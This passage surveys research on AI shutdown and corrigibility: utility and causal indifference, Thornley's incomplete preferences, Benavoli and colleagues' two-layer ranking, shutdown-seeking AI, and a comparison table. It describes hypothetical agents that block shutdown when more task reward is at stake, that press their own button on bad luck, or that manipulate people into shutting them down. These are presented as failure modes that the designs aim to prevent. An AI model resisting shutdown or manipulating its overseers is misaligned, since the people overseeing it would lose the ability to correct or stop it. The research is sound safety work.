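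The agent also behaves as if the button will never be pressed, which gives it an incentive to get itself shut down whenever it has bad luck. Suppose it will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10.

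Carey and Everitt compare this with causal indifference, a later method proposed by Jessica Taylor. The agent prepares both for an order to shut down and for an order to continue, and ignores any influence it has over which order it gets. It therefore has a reason to make the machinery stop if ordered to. But neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed, so she may not know when to press the button.

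In Thorstad's summary, a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes six assumptions about how an agent chooses. Given these, an agent that expects to do better with the button unpressed will prevent people from pressing it, and one that expects to do better with it pressed will get it pressed. Thornley's remedy is to make the agent's preferences incomplete, so that it has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, which is different from thinking them equally good. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music may still be unable to choose after the law firm adds a little to its offer, whereas someone who thought the two exactly equal would now choose law. Similarly, an agent with no preference between short and long runs won't start resisting shutdown because a longer run has become slightly more rewarding.

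Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to behave in this way. The agents collect coins and can reach a button that gives them more time. A well-trained agent chooses at random between the short and the long run, and collects as many coins as it can in whichever one it gets. The agents scored close to the maximum for both choosing at random and collecting coins.

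Thorstad objects that this makes them worse at their work. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run offers 100, an agent that picks either with equal probability gets 50.5 on average, while one that takes the long run gets 100. He calls the loss a safety tax and doubts that it is necessary, because Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when he tells it to. An AI could similarly prefer to continue until someone objects, and treat the objection as a sign that continuing might be disastrous. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which works only if the AI cares at least somewhat about what the person is objecting to. Thorstad is criticizing other people's arguments and doesn't explain how to ensure that it does.

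Benavoli and colleagues put obeying shutdown instructions above everything else. They show that a large bonus for obeying isn't enough. If the bonus is 10 and each remaining task is worth 4, the assistant will obey when two tasks remain, but with three left it gains 12 by blocking the shutdown. An infinite bonus would erase the differences between tasks, since infinity plus 4 is no more than infinity plus 2. They instead rank options in two steps, much as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. The assistant first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown, and compares them by how well they do the task only if they tie. "Non-Archimedean" in their title means that no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of disobedience.

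They also use incomplete preferences, but for the human. If an assistant makes the manager choose between two options she can't compare, such as saving money and keeping a fuller archive, she may choose differently on different days. The assistant will conclude that she makes mistakes and will have less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer "I can't say" avoids this.

The top layer has a drawback that Soares and colleagues identified in 2015, when they warned against making an agent preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs". If nothing can outweigh compliance, an assistant that sees a one-in-a-billion chance that its switch is faulty may check the switch for ever and never do any filing. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar problem with a rule against killing, which could stop a robot from ever driving a car. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear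 and people can prepare for what follows, as a pilot does for the loss of an autopilot. Their model also has the manager give her instruction before the assistant moves, so the model doesn't cover an assistant that could talk her out of giving it.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) takes the opposite approach and gives the AI the goal of being shut down. If it escapes human control, it should switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

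Most of these designs make a machine tolerate shutdown without giving it a reason to ask what people want:

| Design | Why it accepts shutdown | Reason to ask what people want |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | "Stop" is evidence that the action is bad | Yes, while the answer is worth more than it costs |
| Utility indifference | Shutting down is worth as much as carrying on | None |
| Causal indifference | It prepares for either order and ignores its influence over which one comes | None |
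| Incomplete preferences (Thornley) | It has no preference between shorter and longer runs | None |
| Two-layer ranking (Benavoli and colleagues) | Obeying a shutdown order comes before any task | Yes, about the task, if it is uncertain what the human wants |
| Shutdown-seeking | Shutdown is its goal | None |

Designs marked "none" in the table still leave room for an ordinary objective, which a designer could make uncertain and dependent on what people want. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about the files, and a separate reason to stop that would remain even once it thought it knew the answers. The two-layer ranking already combines the two this way, though Benavoli and colleagues leave how to build it for future work.
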